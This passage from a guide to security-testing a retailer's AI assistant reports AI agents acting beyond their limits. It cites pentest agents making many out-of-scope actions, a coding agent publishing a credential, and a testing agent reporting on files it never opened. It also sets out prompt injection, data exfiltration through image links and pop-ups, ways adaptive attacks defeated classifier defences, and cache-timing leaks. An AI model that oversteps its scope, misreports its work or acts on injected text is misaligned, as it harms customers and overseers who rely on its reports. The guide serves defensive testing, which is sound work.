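A cache stores the answer to a request under a key so that the application can reuse it. If the shop's key is only the text of the question, Ben will get Ann's answer when he also asks "Where is my parcel?" Some assistants use a semantic cache, which compares embeddings and returns a stored reply to any sufficiently similar question. The tester asks the question as Ann, then asks it as Ben within seconds, before the entry expires. Ben's question is first worded the same way as Ann's, then differently. If Ann's canary appears in a reply to Ben, the tester empties the cache and repeats Ben's question. If the canary no longer appears, the cache was probably the cause.

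An assistant with long-term memory can reveal one customer's notes to another if the application stores them under the wrong key. The key might identify the browser instead of the customer, or it might be the shop's account with a memory supplier, which all its customers share. Signed in as Ann, the tester asks the assistant to remember a neighbour who takes in her parcels, giving the canary as the neighbour's name. The tester then signs in as Ben, first in the same browser and then in another, and asks what the assistant remembers about his deliveries. If the canary appears only in the shared browser, this suggests that the key is a cookie that remained after Ann's session ended.

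Some shops also index documents that customers upload, such as letters of complaint. The search can return any customer's documents unless the query includes a filter for the signed-in customer. To test for this filter, the tester signs in as Ann and uploads a letter on an unusual subject, then signs in as Ben and asks about that subject. The subject should be unusual because a letter about something common, such as late parcels, would compete with the help pages and might rank too low to appear, even if the filter were missing. The log's list of retrieved passages shows whether the search returned Ann's letter to Ben.

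### The ChatGPT cache fault of March 2023

All four tests send requests one at a time, so they would have missed the best-known leak of this kind. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI's account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected its servers to a cache of user data.

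The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. On each connection, replies came back in the order the requests were sent, and the library used that order to match replies to requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, that reply stayed in the queue, and the next request on the connection received it. Usually the data was of the wrong type, which caused an error. When the type matched, the server accepted another user's data as valid.

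OpenAI had made a change on 20 March that caused a surge in cancelled requests. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI repaired the library and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. A well-chosen cache key would not have helped, because the server requested the right entry but received the reply to a different request.

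To look for such a fault, the tester sends hundreds of overlapping requests from both accounts in staging, closes some connections midway, and searches every reply to Ben's account for Ann's canary. Not finding it is fairly weak evidence that the fault is absent, since the fault depends on timing that a quiet staging server may not reproduce.

### Attacks through a shared chat

More recent ChatGPT flaws have involved the web page instead of the cache. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a cross-account leak on 9 September. The next month, the security company Parameter found another way into other people's accounts, which *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes in detail.

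ChatGPT can turn HTML code in a conversation into a small working page. It runs this preview in a sandbox, a restricted frame that the browser treats as a separate website, so code in the preview can't read the signed-in main page around it. But the main page accepted messages from its frames, because a mathematics library needed them for its on-screen keyboard. The main page didn't check which frame had sent a message, so code in a preview could send one that inserted HTML into the main page.

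The attacker's script could still get past ChatGPT's content security policy, even though the policy allowed scripts from only a handful of domains. YouTube was one of them, and an attacker could get a YouTube service to return a script of their choosing (Willison, 2026, *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*).

The attacker only had to publish the conversation with ChatGPT's normal sharing feature and send someone the link. When a signed-in user opened it, the script ran with that user's login. The researchers confirmed that the script could list the user's conversations, read one that the user had never shared, and send the contents to an outside server. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October and paid a $5,000 bounty.

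If the retailer lets customers share chats, the tester should share one from Ann's account and open it as Ben. The chat should contain a harmless script that tries to read Ben's canary from another conversation. The tester should repeat this with every feature that displays more than text, such as a graph or a product carousel, because each may communicate with the main page in a different way.

### What a fast reply gives away

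Model suppliers run caches too. A model has to process the whole context before it starts a reply. Later tokens don't affect its results for earlier ones, so when two prompts begin with the same text, the supplier can process that text once and reuse the results. This is called prompt caching, and it makes the second reply cheaper and quicker to start.

The time saved by caching can reveal what another user has sent. An attacker who suspects that someone submitted a particular document sends the same text and measures the wait for the first token. If the two users share a cache, an unusually short wait suggests that the supplier had already processed the text. The attacker learns only whether the guess was right, and the guess has to match from the beginning, so the method works much better for confirming a suspected text than for discovering an unknown one.

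Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford measured how common this was in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). For each commercial API, they used a statistical test to compare response times for prompts it had already received with those for new random prompts. To find out who shared the cache, they sent the earlier copy from the same account, a colleague's account or an unrelated organisation's account. They detected caching at eight of 17 suppliers, and seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all customers. They reported their results to the suppliers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as separating organisations' caches or documenting how caching worked.

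Even if the supplier keeps a separate cache for each organisation, Ann and Ben share one, because all the shop's prompts reach the supplier under the shop's account. Whether Ann can exploit this depends on the order of the text in the prompt. If the application puts a customer number near the start, Ann's prompts differ from Ben's from that point on, so she can't match anything he wrote. If personal details come after the conversation, she can test guesses about other customers' opening messages. Moving the customer number earlier reduces the savings from caching, since customers then share only the text before it.

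To test for the leak, Ben sends a long random message, and Ann then sends the same message and a new one of equal length, in random order. The tester repeats this perhaps a hundred times and compares the response times, because a single fast reply could be due to ordinary variation in network delay. Each round needs new text, because Ann's own attempt puts the message into the cache. The tester should also run this test on the shop's semantic cache. The difference should be much easier to see there, because the application skips the model entirely, even when a question is only similar to an earlier one.

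### Ways out of the chat window

A model's reply to a customer can also leak that customer's data to an outside party. The attacker usually gets the model to put the data in a web address that a program then opens.

| Channel | What sends the data | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | The browser, as soon as it displays the reply | A request to the test server with Ben's canary in the address |
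| Link preview | A chat or email program that opens links to show a title | The same request, although nobody clicked |
| Web-fetching tool | The application's server | A request from the shop's network, or a lookup of the test server's name |
| Emailed transcript | The shop's mail server | A transcript in a mailbox that isn't on Ben's account |

A computer has to look up a server's numerical address before it can connect, so if the canary is part of the server's name, the lookup in the third row can leak it even when a firewall blocks the connection. For transcripts, the application should take the email address from the customer's account, never from the model or the chat.

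EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, used an image to leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search added the email to the context, and the model put confidential text into an image's address. Loading the image sent the text to the attacker, so the employee didn't have to click on anything.

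Copilot had three defences against this. A classifier checked for injected instructions, but the attacker had worded them as if for a human reader. The application removed outside links from replies but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said no customers had been affected.

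Lists of approved domains also failed in the Salesforce case ForcedLeak, because one domain's registration had expired, and in the October attack on ChatGPT, because of YouTube. Such a list is safe only if outsiders can't misuse any of the domains on it. The tester should therefore confirm who owns each domain on the retailer's list and check whether it redirects visitors, fetches other pages or returns whatever a visitor supplies.

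### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI took a stricter approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. It is meant to stop data from reaching an attacker even when the model follows injected instructions. Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around it, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

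The flaw was again in the HTML preview. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* explains that the preview ran in nested frames whose permissions still allowed pop-up windows. An attacker could open a pop-up that neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted, and send chat data out through it. The hostile content could arrive in a shared chat, a customised version of ChatGPT, or a prompt that the user pasted in. In the desktop application, the attack needed no click from the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

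Blocking outgoing requests is still worthwhile, but the block has to cover every component that can open a URL. If the retailer's chat supplier offers a mode that does this, the tester should turn it on, then try a test URL in an image, a preview, a pop-up and a file download. A single request in the test server's log is enough to report a finding.

### The companies behind the chat box

Ben's message may pass through companies that the retailer has no contract with. The chatbot supplier may send it to a model router, a company that offers many models through one connection. The router forwards it to an inference provider, which runs the model. Encryption protects the message between companies, but each one has to decrypt it to handle it, as iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026) points out. Any of them can keep a log of it.

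Several inference providers reported incidents in November 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a breach at Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion AI, another company's assistant. An intruder at NEAR AI exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that ran its models. NEAR AI (2026) acknowledged in its incident report that the intruder could have watched customers' requests as one server processed them, including requests in its confidential mode. Its logs also exposed two customers' access keys.

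Together AI's *Security event* concerns prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code, and an intruder downloaded the samples, which included five fake credentials that security researchers had planted.

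### HD Moore's two million canaries

The Dragos experiment relied on planted credentials like these. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer and the creator of the penetration testing tool Metasploit, published the results on 19 November. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breached providers, stolen prompts, and providers that ignored customers' Zero Data Retention settings. Under Zero Data Retention, a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and replies after processing them.

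Each secret went into only one prompt, so when someone used it, the researchers could identify the prompt, model, router and privacy setting. The secrets included web links, server names, passwords, and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts that logged every use. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how the researchers also traced the route behind each service. An image link in a request revealed the address of every system that opened it, and a slightly malformed request made each router pass back the error from the company behind it. Several hundred of about 2,000 routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

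The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the researchers sent a couple of hundred cloud keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole all of those requests. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours and attempted to create new accounts to keep access, as The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports. Real customers' prompts went through the same systems, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

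Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, anybody can resell access to models, and requests go to the cheapest seller. Some sellers switched on logging and used what they collected. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. One of the stolen secrets had arrived through a router that forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

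A Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. The same happened when the researchers sent the prompts to US companies that host the lab's models. Moore's article doesn't name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified it as MiniMax.

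*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net, 2026) summarises an explanation that MiniMax published on 24 November. A security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in its logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that other content had reached third parties.

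Somebody posted one of the links in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the researchers sent it, and people opened it from six devices in Beijing and Shanghai within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, and concludes that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. A log containing only web addresses would also have included the whole link, so this incident doesn't by itself refute MiniMax's account. It does suggest that the data reached people as well as an automatic scanner.

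### What a "no retention" promise covers

In two of the breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked Zero Data Retention. The providers may have kept their promise not to store these requests, because they still have to process each prompt, and an intruder can copy it at that moment. In the largest breach, the attacker also obtained requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker stole the requests where they first arrived, though nobody has confirmed this.

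A setting also binds only the companies that agreed to it. After the research, the model router OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew no-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that some of the 125 lost the status only as a precaution, and that the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter is adapting the canary method to run such checks continuously.

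The experiment doesn't show what share of all AI traffic leaks. Dragos chose which services to test and hasn't named the breached providers. The experiment could also detect only readers who used what they found, so it would have missed anyone who copied customers' addresses but never used the planted keys.

### Testing the retailer's own suppliers

The tester can repeat the experiment on a small scale. In staging, the tester puts a unique link and a canary key in the delivery note of Ann's order, then asks the assistant about the order so that the lookup result carries both to the model. Each request gets a new link and key, and the tester records the time, route and privacy setting. The assistant's own web-fetching tools must be off, or they might open the link and raise a false alarm. Some requests should bypass the router and go straight to the model's developer. If the only links opened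 or keys used are ones sent through the router, the leak is probably in the router or one of the providers behind it.

The tester has to keep watching long after the other tests end. The Feishu link surfaced after more than three weeks, and a large US provider was still visiting one link more than two months after a single request. A few canaries sent in one week would also miss a thief who is only occasionally active, so the retailer should keep sending them after the testers leave. Dragos recommends that developers do this and treat any use of a canary as an incident.

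The retailer can also send its requests through fewer companies. Dragos advises companies to choose the providers themselves, avoid reseller marketplaces and check that privacy settings change where requests go. OpenRouter, for example, has one setting that restricts requests to no-retention endpoints and another that excludes providers that may store data. Opting out of training does not prevent storage, because a provider can keep prompts without training on them. A direct contract with a large provider leaves fewer companies to trust. Running an open model on the retailer's own computers removes the outside provider, but Dragos thinks that makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

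## How many attempts are enough, and who makes them

A tester might type a refund attack into the retailer's chat and get a refusal, then send the same words in a new conversation and see the assistant request a £500 refund. At each step of a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unlikely token early in the reply can change the rest of it, so a single refusal shows only that the attack doesn't work every time.

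### What a run of failures proves

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and no try affects another. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 10 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it work, while an attacker who tries it 200 times has about an 87% chance.

The formula also gives the highest success rate consistent with a run of failures. An attack with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. After ten failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than 26%, which is weak assurance for a tool that pays out money. For longer runs of *n* failures, the limit is close to 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

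| Tries, all failed | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of having caught a 1% attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |

These limits apply only to the attack that the tester repeated. Quarkslab's 129 failed attempts gave almost no evidence of what would happen when the testers asked for raw JSON.

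A successful attack needs repeating too. If a tester sends a thousand different messages and one works, that message may work half the time or may have worked only by chance. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded at least once in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Many failed the second time, even against the model on which they had first worked. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The tester should therefore measure the success rate on new attempts and exclude the original success.

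The number of test attempts needed depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. A customer who types attacks into the chat has to make each attempt personally, and staff may notice. A planted review creates a new attempt whenever a customer's question retrieves it. If 5,000 customers do so and the review works one time in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. The retailer might accept a 1% success rate for an attack that makes the assistant rude, but require a much lower rate for one that redirects parcels. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes. At that point, it is usually less work to add a check in ordinary code, which a tester can verify in a few attempts.

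### Tries that affect one another

The formula assumes that tries are independent. Testers can easily break this assumption by accident, such as by running every try in one conversation, as in the TicketOracle experiment. If the model refuses once and then keeps repeating itself, ten refusals may provide little more evidence than one. The retailer's tester should start a new conversation for each try and clear the assistant's long-term memory. The tester should also turn off the shop's semantic cache, or the application may return the first refusal 300 times without calling the model.

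Averaging over different tasks causes another error. VentureBeat reports a test from Anthropic's February 2026 system card in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, nearly all attacks would have succeeded long before then. Some tasks were probably easy to attack, while attacks on others failed every time. A tester who reports one average for the retailer's four tools could similarly hide that the refund tool fails often and the other three never do.

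Attackers also learn from refusals. A person who reads a refusal and rewords the request is making a different attack, with a different chance of success. Three hundred failed attempts with the same text therefore put no upper limit on how likely that person is to succeed.

### Counting effects instead of replies

These numbers are meaningful only once the tester has defined what counts as a success. At the retailer, the best criteria are effects that ordinary code can check, such as Ann's canary appearing in Ben's session, an entry in the test ledger or a changed address in the order system.

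Dziemian and colleagues' study shows how much the definition of success affects the measured rate. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call. In most scenarios, a second model also scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it hid the attack from the user, and every score had to exceed 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the harmful call about 16% of the time but met both conditions only 8.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the attack in about a quarter of the cases where it made the call. The retailer would lose the money whether or not the reply mentioned the refund, so the published rates are too low for its purposes.

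Some outcomes leave no trace in a database, such as a reply that paraphrases the staff rules on goodwill refunds, so testers often have a language model judge them. The judge can mistake a failed attempt for a successful one, for example when the assistant claims to have issued a refund but never called the tool. It can also miss a success, such as when the assistant discloses the rules in another language or as a riddle.

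False alarms distort results most when successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge flags 90% of successes and 5% of failures. It will flag 9 successes and about 50 failures. The tester would report a success rate of 5.9% when the true rate is 1%, and only about one in seven flagged attempts would be a real success.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, recommend sending whatever the first judge flags to a second one. In this example, a second judge with the same error rates would keep 8 of the 9 real successes and only 2 or 3 of the failures. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Two copies of the same model would probably misjudge the same replies, so the second would add little. A database lookup or a person makes a better second judge.

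Noumi and colleagues also warn against recording a reply that the judge couldn't evaluate as a failed attack. The replies that are hardest to score tend to be the most evasive and the most serious. If a test of 200 attempts has 4 successes and 10 replies that nobody could score, the success rate is between 2% and 7%.

An automated attacker makes the judge's errors worse because it keeps whatever scores well. It may learn to write messages that the judge counts as successful even though they don't affect the assistant. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

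### The tools and their loop

Testers use tools to automate repeated attempts, such as sending the same message 300 times. The tools generate a set of attacks, send them to the target and score the replies. Some tools then alter the attacks that came closest to succeeding and send them again. Finally, a person replays each reported success in a new session and checks the log and the ledger to see what the attack did.

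Garak, an open-source scanner now developed by the chip company NVIDIA, sends a model sets of prompts called probes, each aimed at a known weakness, and uses detectors to check the replies. It covers many published attacks quickly and is useful for comparing two versions of a model. But most of its probes are fixed, and its standard detectors look only at text. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a typical result: OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b passed 253 of 256 checks with one prompt injection probe, which AVID marks in green as a score of 98.8. Three failures in 256 are consistent with a true failure rate for that probe of between about 0.2% and 3.4%. The model had no refund tool in the test, so the score does not measure whether an attacker could get it to issue a refund.

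Microsoft's PyRIT includes converters that re-encode a message, multi-message attacks in which a second model writes each message after reading the last reply, and a choice of scorers. The multi-message attacks make it suitable for testing gradual pressure, which a list of single prompts can't reproduce. The tester has to define the goal, connect PyRIT to the shop's chat and choose a scorer. If the scorer is a language model, its errors affect every figure.

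Security consultants who test applications developed Spikee. It combines documents, hostile instructions and ways of disguising those instructions into a set of attacks for one application. The tester could use it to produce several hundred versions of a planted review, each containing a request for a specific test order. Its coverage depends on what the tester puts in, so it won't attack the delivery note if nobody thinks of that as a place for hostile text.

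None of these tools has a record of which orders belong to Ann. Unless the tester writes a scorer that detects Ann's canary or reads the ledger, the tools will pass a polite reply to Ben even if it contains Ann's address.

### Fixed lists against attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks gives repeatable results, but developers can train a model or filter on the same attacks or very similar ones. To examine how much this inflates the results, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods that adapted to each defence. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

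All the researchers' methods followed the same loop. The attacker proposed candidate texts, scored them against the target, and used the best to write the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrote the most successful candidates. In another version, the researchers trained the attacking model, rewarding it for each success. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

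The table shows some of the results for prompt injection. The first three defences had let through only 1 to 2% of a standard set of fixed attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
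| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags hostile text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

Many of the texts that got past the classifiers presented the harmful action as a routine step that company policy required before the user's task. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine messages.

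These attackers had advantages a customer wouldn't have. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how long it would take. They put no tight limit on computing power, and the search attack had access to the classifiers' confidence scores. Still, the attack on MELON worked 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence. The people in the contest had limited information and feedback, but together they succeeded on every task in a selected subset, where the search attack succeeded 69% of the time.

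AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found a similar pattern when it tested jailbreaks on leading models in June 2026. Ciphers, role play and other fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the successes came from attacks in which a second model reworded the prompt after each refusal, usually within one or two revisions.

Some of the defences that Deep and colleagues tested failed only after dozens of rounds, so trying many different attacks and giving up on each after a few revisions could miss similar weaknesses. A sensible plan for the retailer is to give most attacks a handful of revisions and reserve a few long campaigns for the refund tool and the staff-only documents. The fixed list is still worth running, because it takes little effort and the developers can rerun it after every change.

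### What public competitions have found

Large contests with prizes give some idea of what many people can do when they adapt freely. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, against 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. (These averages are higher than 62,000 divided by 1.8 million, so the researchers must have calculated them on a different basis.)

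The researchers then replayed a selection of the attacks. With ten attempts per task, they could make most of the models break nearly every rule. The attacks also worked on two models that weren't in the contest, so a retailer can't assume that a new model will resist attacks written for an old one.

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on a successor competition. Over about three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by writing text for a fixed place in an email, review, web page or code file that an agent would read. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, as the retailer's assistant does, at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

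Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.5% of them worked, but that was enough to break 13 of the 37 scenarios at least once. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attempt worked in all 37. The retailer needs the success rate per attempt to judge how much work an attacker faces, and the number of scenarios broken to judge what the attacker could eventually get.

Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Successes against some models jumped when someone found a reusable template. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with tiny changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

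Which attacks a tester starts with also matters. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A tester with a limited budget should start with attacks that have succeeded against strong models, and should treat a deployment's resistance to an old public list of attacks as weak evidence that it is secure.

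The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. But they got only one turn. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning off, and Kimi K2, the only model the researchers tried both ways, resisted somewhat better with it on. Many of the researchers work for companies whose models were in the contest.

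### Suppliers' own figures

Model suppliers publish their own injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table collects figures from 2026. The Claude Fable 5 figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the card, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The figures for the last two models come from ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

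| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Screen control, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
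| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Direct | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | 2.87% |

In OpenAI's own tests, direct attacks on its models now rarely work. Indirect attacks, such as those planted in reviews, succeed about 75 times as often on GPT-5.6 Sol and hundreds of times as often on the two GPT-6 models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored anywhere from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the conditions.

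The table's rows are risky to compare because their percentages may come from different tests. GPT-6 Astra appears worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting indirect attacks, but GPT-5.6 Sol's percentage is an average across OpenAI's own indirect tests, while ctsd lists GPT-6 Astra's beside a figure of 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. A low rate against one automated attacker doesn't show how often human attackers would succeed, as the difference between 69% and 100% in Nasr and colleagues' study illustrates.

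Both companies have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in agents among the contents of Anthropic's new system card, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Before relying on any figure in either card, the retailer should find out how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacks adapted, and whether the safeguards were ones the retailer will use. The supplier also didn't test the model with the retailer's own prompts, tools and reviews. If the reported attack success rate is low, the retailer should expect more failed attempts in its penetration test and plan for more attempts overall.

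### Testers who use language models

Most penetration testers now use language models to help make these attempts. In *Beyond Automation*'s survey, 159 of 167 respondents (95%) had used such tools for penetration testing in the previous year. More than half of those mainly used general coding agents, and 60 usually gave the model a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps. The researchers recruited respondents through security communities and personal contacts, and 38% of respondents didn't work in security, so the share among professional testers could be different.

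The researchers also ran an experiment with 40 people, matched in pairs by experience. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company network. One person in each pair could use Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same agent also made one attempt alone. Experts scored the severity of each finding from 1 to 8 points.

| | People without the agent | People with the agent | Agent alone |
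|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, average | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Points, average | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Found a flaw inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions outside the agreed scope, average | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

The agent alone produced more findings than the average person in either group but never got past the outer part of the network. The highest-scoring person worked without the agent. People working without it found 16 flaws that nobody using it found, 11 of them rated high or critical.

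The target was an ordinary network, so the experiment doesn't show how well such agents find flaws in AI assistants. The closest evidence is the contest in which people outdid the automated search attack, though that contest tested hostile text rather than missing access checks. An agent could certainly run the tests in the retailer's permission matrix once a person had written it. It is less clear whether the agent would notice, without being told, that an employee shouldn't see another department's cases, because that rule may exist only in the retailer's policies.

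Participants who used the agent tended to follow similar attack paths. Ten runs of one agent are therefore not independent, and may all miss the same flaw. A retailer that pays for repeated automated tests will probably learn more if some of them use a different model, or if a person picks the starting point.

Automated reports need checking as well. Noumi and colleagues describe a run in which their own testing system confidently reported on files it had never opened, after its early evidence had dropped out of the model's context window. They estimate that a 200,000-token window holds fewer than seven phases of a typical test. In their system, a separate short-lived agent now carries out each phase, stores the evidence outside the conversation and passes on only a summary. The retailer's tester should be able to match every finding to a stored request, a reply and a log entry.

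The actions outside the agreed scope are the most worrying result for a company that orders a test. Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent went out of scope at least once, compared with two of those without it, although four people accounted for most of these actions. All of them had told the agent what the scope was. Noumi and colleagues argue that a prompt can't enforce such a limit, particularly when the agent is reading hostile text, and that ordinary code has to approve each request before the agent can send it. At the retailer, that code would allow only requests to the staging server from the test accounts, and would stop the agent when it reached its spending cap.

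## How serious a finding is and how it is reported

By the end of a test, the retailer may have dozens of findings, and its developers need to know which to fix first. A finding is serious if it lets someone cross a boundary the retailer meant to enforce, such as the one between Ann's orders and Ben's, and get data or take an action that matters. The rating also depends on how often the attack works and how much access and effort it takes. An attack that any visitor can repeat from a browser is worse than one that requires a stolen employee login.

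Microsoft rates prompt injection in its own products by the harm that results. The rating is critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click a link, the rating drops one level to important.

The table rates three findings that the testers might make at the retailer.

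| Finding | Boundary crossed | What the attacker gains | Access and effort | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt without secrets | None | The wording of the shop's rules | Any visitor, a few messages | Informational |
| Ann's address in Ben's session | Between customers | A home address, then others | An account and an order number; works every time | High |
| Refund triggered by a planted review | Between a stranger's text and the refund tool | Depends on whose order the shop refunds | One review; works in some conversations | High or critical |

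If the system prompt shows that the £50 refund limit exists only as an instruction to the model, the tester should report the missing limit in the refund service as a separate finding with its own rating.

One leaked address can seriously harm a customer who is hiding from a violent partner. The missing check that allows the leak also exposes every other order.

For the refund, the tester has to find out who gets the money. If the refund service checks that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, Ann's review can only trigger a refund of Ben's order to Ben's card. The shop loses money, but Ann gains nothing. Without that check, the review can name Ann's own order, and the finding is critical. The attack works only after Ben asks a question, but he would have asked it anyway, so this requirement shouldn't lower the rating.

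According to tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), many bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, require an attack to work at least half the time. For a language model, this rule would exclude most real findings. A planted review that works 8% of the time would be excluded, even though every customer whose question retrieves it gives the attacker another chance.

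### Where CVSS fits badly

Most security teams score flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It rates each flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much exploiting it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

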